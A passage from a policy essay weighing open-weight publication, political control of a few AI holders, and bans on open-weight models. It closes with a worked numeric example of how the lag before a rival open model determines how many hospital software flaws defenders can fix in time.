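He supports openness within limits. He proposes a "research commons", in which universities, companies, governments and donors would share computing power and advanced models, so that scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He also expects the commons to improve safety, since medicine and aviation got safer when many people could find and correct mistakes. That approach works when the mistakes are survivable, as a plane crash is for the aviation industry. A pandemic caused by a published model would do too much harm to be an acceptable way of finding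 the model's flaws.

Other supporters care more about publishing the models themselves. In July 2026, Nvidia and other companies defended open weights as a shared foundation for American software in a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to ComplexDiscovery, the 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, and they asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions". More than 230 organisations have since signed, according to the blog post *Responsibility follows control*.

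Critics reply that publishing weights spreads the use of a model much more than it spreads control over AI. Someone who downloads a model can adapt it, but still lacks the chips, data and staff to build the next one. The original developer can copy volunteers' improvements into its own products and hire the best volunteers, which may strengthen its position. Sharing the benefits of AI also doesn't always require sharing the model. If a model that designs drugs could also design poisons, a laboratory could restrict access to the model and sell the drugs cheaply to everyone.

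This reply is mostly right about who leads the field. Konwinski's comparison with the internet supports it, because a few companies came to dominate search and social media even though anyone could use the internet's open standards. But open weights let customers leave a supplier that cuts them off, much as free encryption software let people avoid the weakened products of the 1990s.

All sides have large commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, Anthropic sells access to private ones, and Konwinski co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, both of which benefit from cheap models. Schmidt has backed Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer, according to State of AI. That investment conflicts with his argument for tighter controls.

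Lawful users lose less under wide distribution than under any other proposal, and it needs no enforcement. However, nobody can reverse it. If a published model turns out to be good at making viruses, its release will have checked corporate power but also created the risk that the formula for many holders predicts.

### A few holders under political control

Another option is to accept that a few organisations will hold the strongest models for a time, but change who decides how they use them. American policy has moved partly in this direction. *US export controls on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted*, a commentary from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes a shift from emergency bans towards "managed access", in which the government reviews models before release and trusted partners use them early. It presents this approach as more sustainable than an open-ended ban.

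The case for going further is that neither the companies nor the government is neutral. A company wants sales and may choose outside testers who are unlikely to embarrass it. A government may want the model for its spies. An independent body could instead decide who gets access, using published criteria, and hear appeals from people it refuses.

One objection is that such a body would become another powerful holder of AI, and that those it regulates could gain control of it, as London's stationers used licensing for their own profit. Requiring several parties to agree would help, but only if they answered to different people, which the two agencies holding the Clipper chip's keys did not. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, is a better precedent because it reports to a board of 35 countries, but it is slow. Its board spent six years asking Iran about undeclared sites, whereas an AI model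 goes out of date in months, so a similar body would need to agree on most of its rules before a dangerous model appeared.

Allies would want a guarantee that nobody will cut off their access. The June 2026 order came while the Trump administration was trying to sell American AI abroad, and *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) says this contradiction could hurt that effort. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the policy researcher Saif Khan predicts that much of the world will now lean somewhat more towards Chinese open-weight models. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, reports that these models' share of the use of leading models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, has risen from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61%. OpenRouter's customers tend to shop around for cheap models, so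 China's share of all AI use is probably much lower.

A written promise of access would give little assurance unless the government gave up the power to break it, as the United States did with GPS. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to let an allied government run its own copy of the model in its own territory. But every copy is another target for thieves, and the ally could misuse it. The supplier could ask for inspections in return, as under the NPT, but would then face the complaint made about that treaty, that its rules permanently favour whoever had the technology first.

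Political control would make a small group of holders more trustworthy, but it would not keep the group small. It could regulate a capability only until someone outside its control published a comparable model.

### What a ban on open-weight models would require

For that reason, some people want to stop developers from publishing model weights. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could carry it out, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. The answers depend on the type of ban.

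In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed the idea, although Anthropic competes with those models, because the ban would restrict legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be criminals or terrorists. A bill from Senator Josh Hawley, described in Just Security, would go further and ban the import of any Chinese model. Attackers abroad could still use Chinese models, and the bill would not cover dangerous models from other places, such as France or California.

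A ban aimed at misuse would have to cover every model that failed a safety test, whoever made it. The government would need the following:

- a test that developers must pass before publishing, with a pass mark that officials keep up to date
- authority over the websites that host weights and the companies that rent out computers to run them
- a way to deal with copies that people already have
- a law that survives a challenge in court
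- cooperation from other countries whose companies publish strong models.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the ban would be easier to enforce than critics think, because most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four companies are subject to American law. It compares the ban to gun laws, which it says protect the public even though some criminals ignore them.

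That is a reasonable point about today's largest models, which people can share privately but few can run at home. The control point would weaken as smaller models gained the same ability. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to a capability controls it at all, or only determines who can use it easily. Making something harder to get can still matter, as it did for people who wanted to read authors listed on the Catholic indexes. But someone planning to kill thousands of people would presumably put up with more inconvenience than a casual reader.

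Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether courts would treat weights as speech, and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system either way. Weights are harder to call speech than the encryption code that Judge Patel protected in the 1990s, because nobody can read them and training sets them automatically.

Until recently, China's cooperation seemed the least likely item on the list. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers running restricted Chinese models on overseas servers but not accessing them over the internet. American officials did almost the opposite in June, when they restricted use of a service whose weights had never left the company.

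CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. It also cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options for limiting foreign access, including barring public release. But the draft is not a ban, and six days after it appeared, a social media account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

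China also has reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, explains that open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of chips. If China stopped, the supply of strong open-weight models would shrink considerably, even without an American ban. Access to AI would then be closer to access to guns in Tokugawa Japan, where one authority controlled most of the routes for importing them.

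A general ban still does badly when judged by the historical conditions. The threshold would keep moving, and lawful users would lose much, including the defenders at Hugging Face who used a Chinese model to fight off a break-in. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that penalising open models in the United States would give other countries the lead in them.

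A narrow ban is more likely to succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. Few lawful users would lose much, especially if developers could publish models trained without the dangerous biology. The standard is also tied to a fixed level of human skill, although more people could train models that meet it as training gets cheaper. Amodei prefers mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or private. He thinks China might cooperate in a limited way against biological weapons because it would also suffer from a pandemic.

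*Beyond the Binary* (2026) generalises this approach into tiers, with developers releasing more of a model as they show that it is safe. One practical reason to draft such rules early is that, as Astral Codex Ten suggests, governments will probably panic and ban all open models if the models cause billions of dollars of damage through hacking.

### A worked example: six months or two

The value of a delay depends on what defenders can finish before it ends. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company finds on 1 January that its new model can break into the software that hospitals use, and that somebody will publish an equally capable open-weight model on 1 July. The software contains 1,000 serious flaws. Vetting partners and beginning repairs takes one month. Software makers then fix 200 flaws a month, and hospitals need two months to install each fix.

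The people who make and maintain the software hospitals use should get access first. Hospitals usually cannot repair it themselves, and one fix protects every hospital that installs it. These developers and maintainers would need money and staff as well as the model, given how slowly volunteers could handle the reports from Project Glasswing. Hospitals' security teams and the firms that help them should come next, because they know which old machines nobody can update. Suppliers in allied countries should get access as soon as American ones, since attackers can reach the same software anywhere.

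Because hospitals take two months to install a fix, they need it by 1 May. With the lag in months, the number of flaws they have closed when the open model arrives is

200 × (lag − 1 − 2)

or 600 with a six-month lag. Software makers will have finished the other 400 fixes by 1 July, but the hospitals will not have installed them. The makers should therefore begin with the flaws that could do most harm. Hospitals should also install each fix quickly, because attackers can learn from published fixes.

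Now suppose the open model arrives after two months, on 1 March. For hospitals to install a fix in time, it would have to be ready by 1 January, the day the company discovered the problem. The makers would have finished 200 fixes by the time the model arrived, but no hospital would have installed any of them. Hiring twice as many programmers would double the number of fixes but still leave every hospital exposed.

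The last column of the table shows what happens if everyone prepares in advance. The company has already vetted its partners, so repairs begin on the first day, and hospitals install fixes within about a week.

| Lag before the open model | Fixes finished | Fixes installed in hospitals | Installed with advance preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 200 | 0 | 350 |
| 4 months | 600 | 200 | 750 |
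| 6 months | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |

Without preparation, hospitals would need a lag of 4.75 months to install 350 fixes. Preparation reduces the lag they need by 2.75 months in this example, and it does not require anyone to restrict a model. A government could pay for this preparation before knowing which company would make the discovery or how soon a rival would follow.

If the two-month lag caught everyone unprepared, hospitals would have to rely on cruder measures. They could disconnect their most exposed machines from the internet, store backups where an intruder could not reach them, and practise treating patients without computers. Officials could ask the open model's developer to delay its release, although Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for only two weeks. There might be no similar stopgap for a new virus, and a vaccine that took two years would not be ready in time under either lag.
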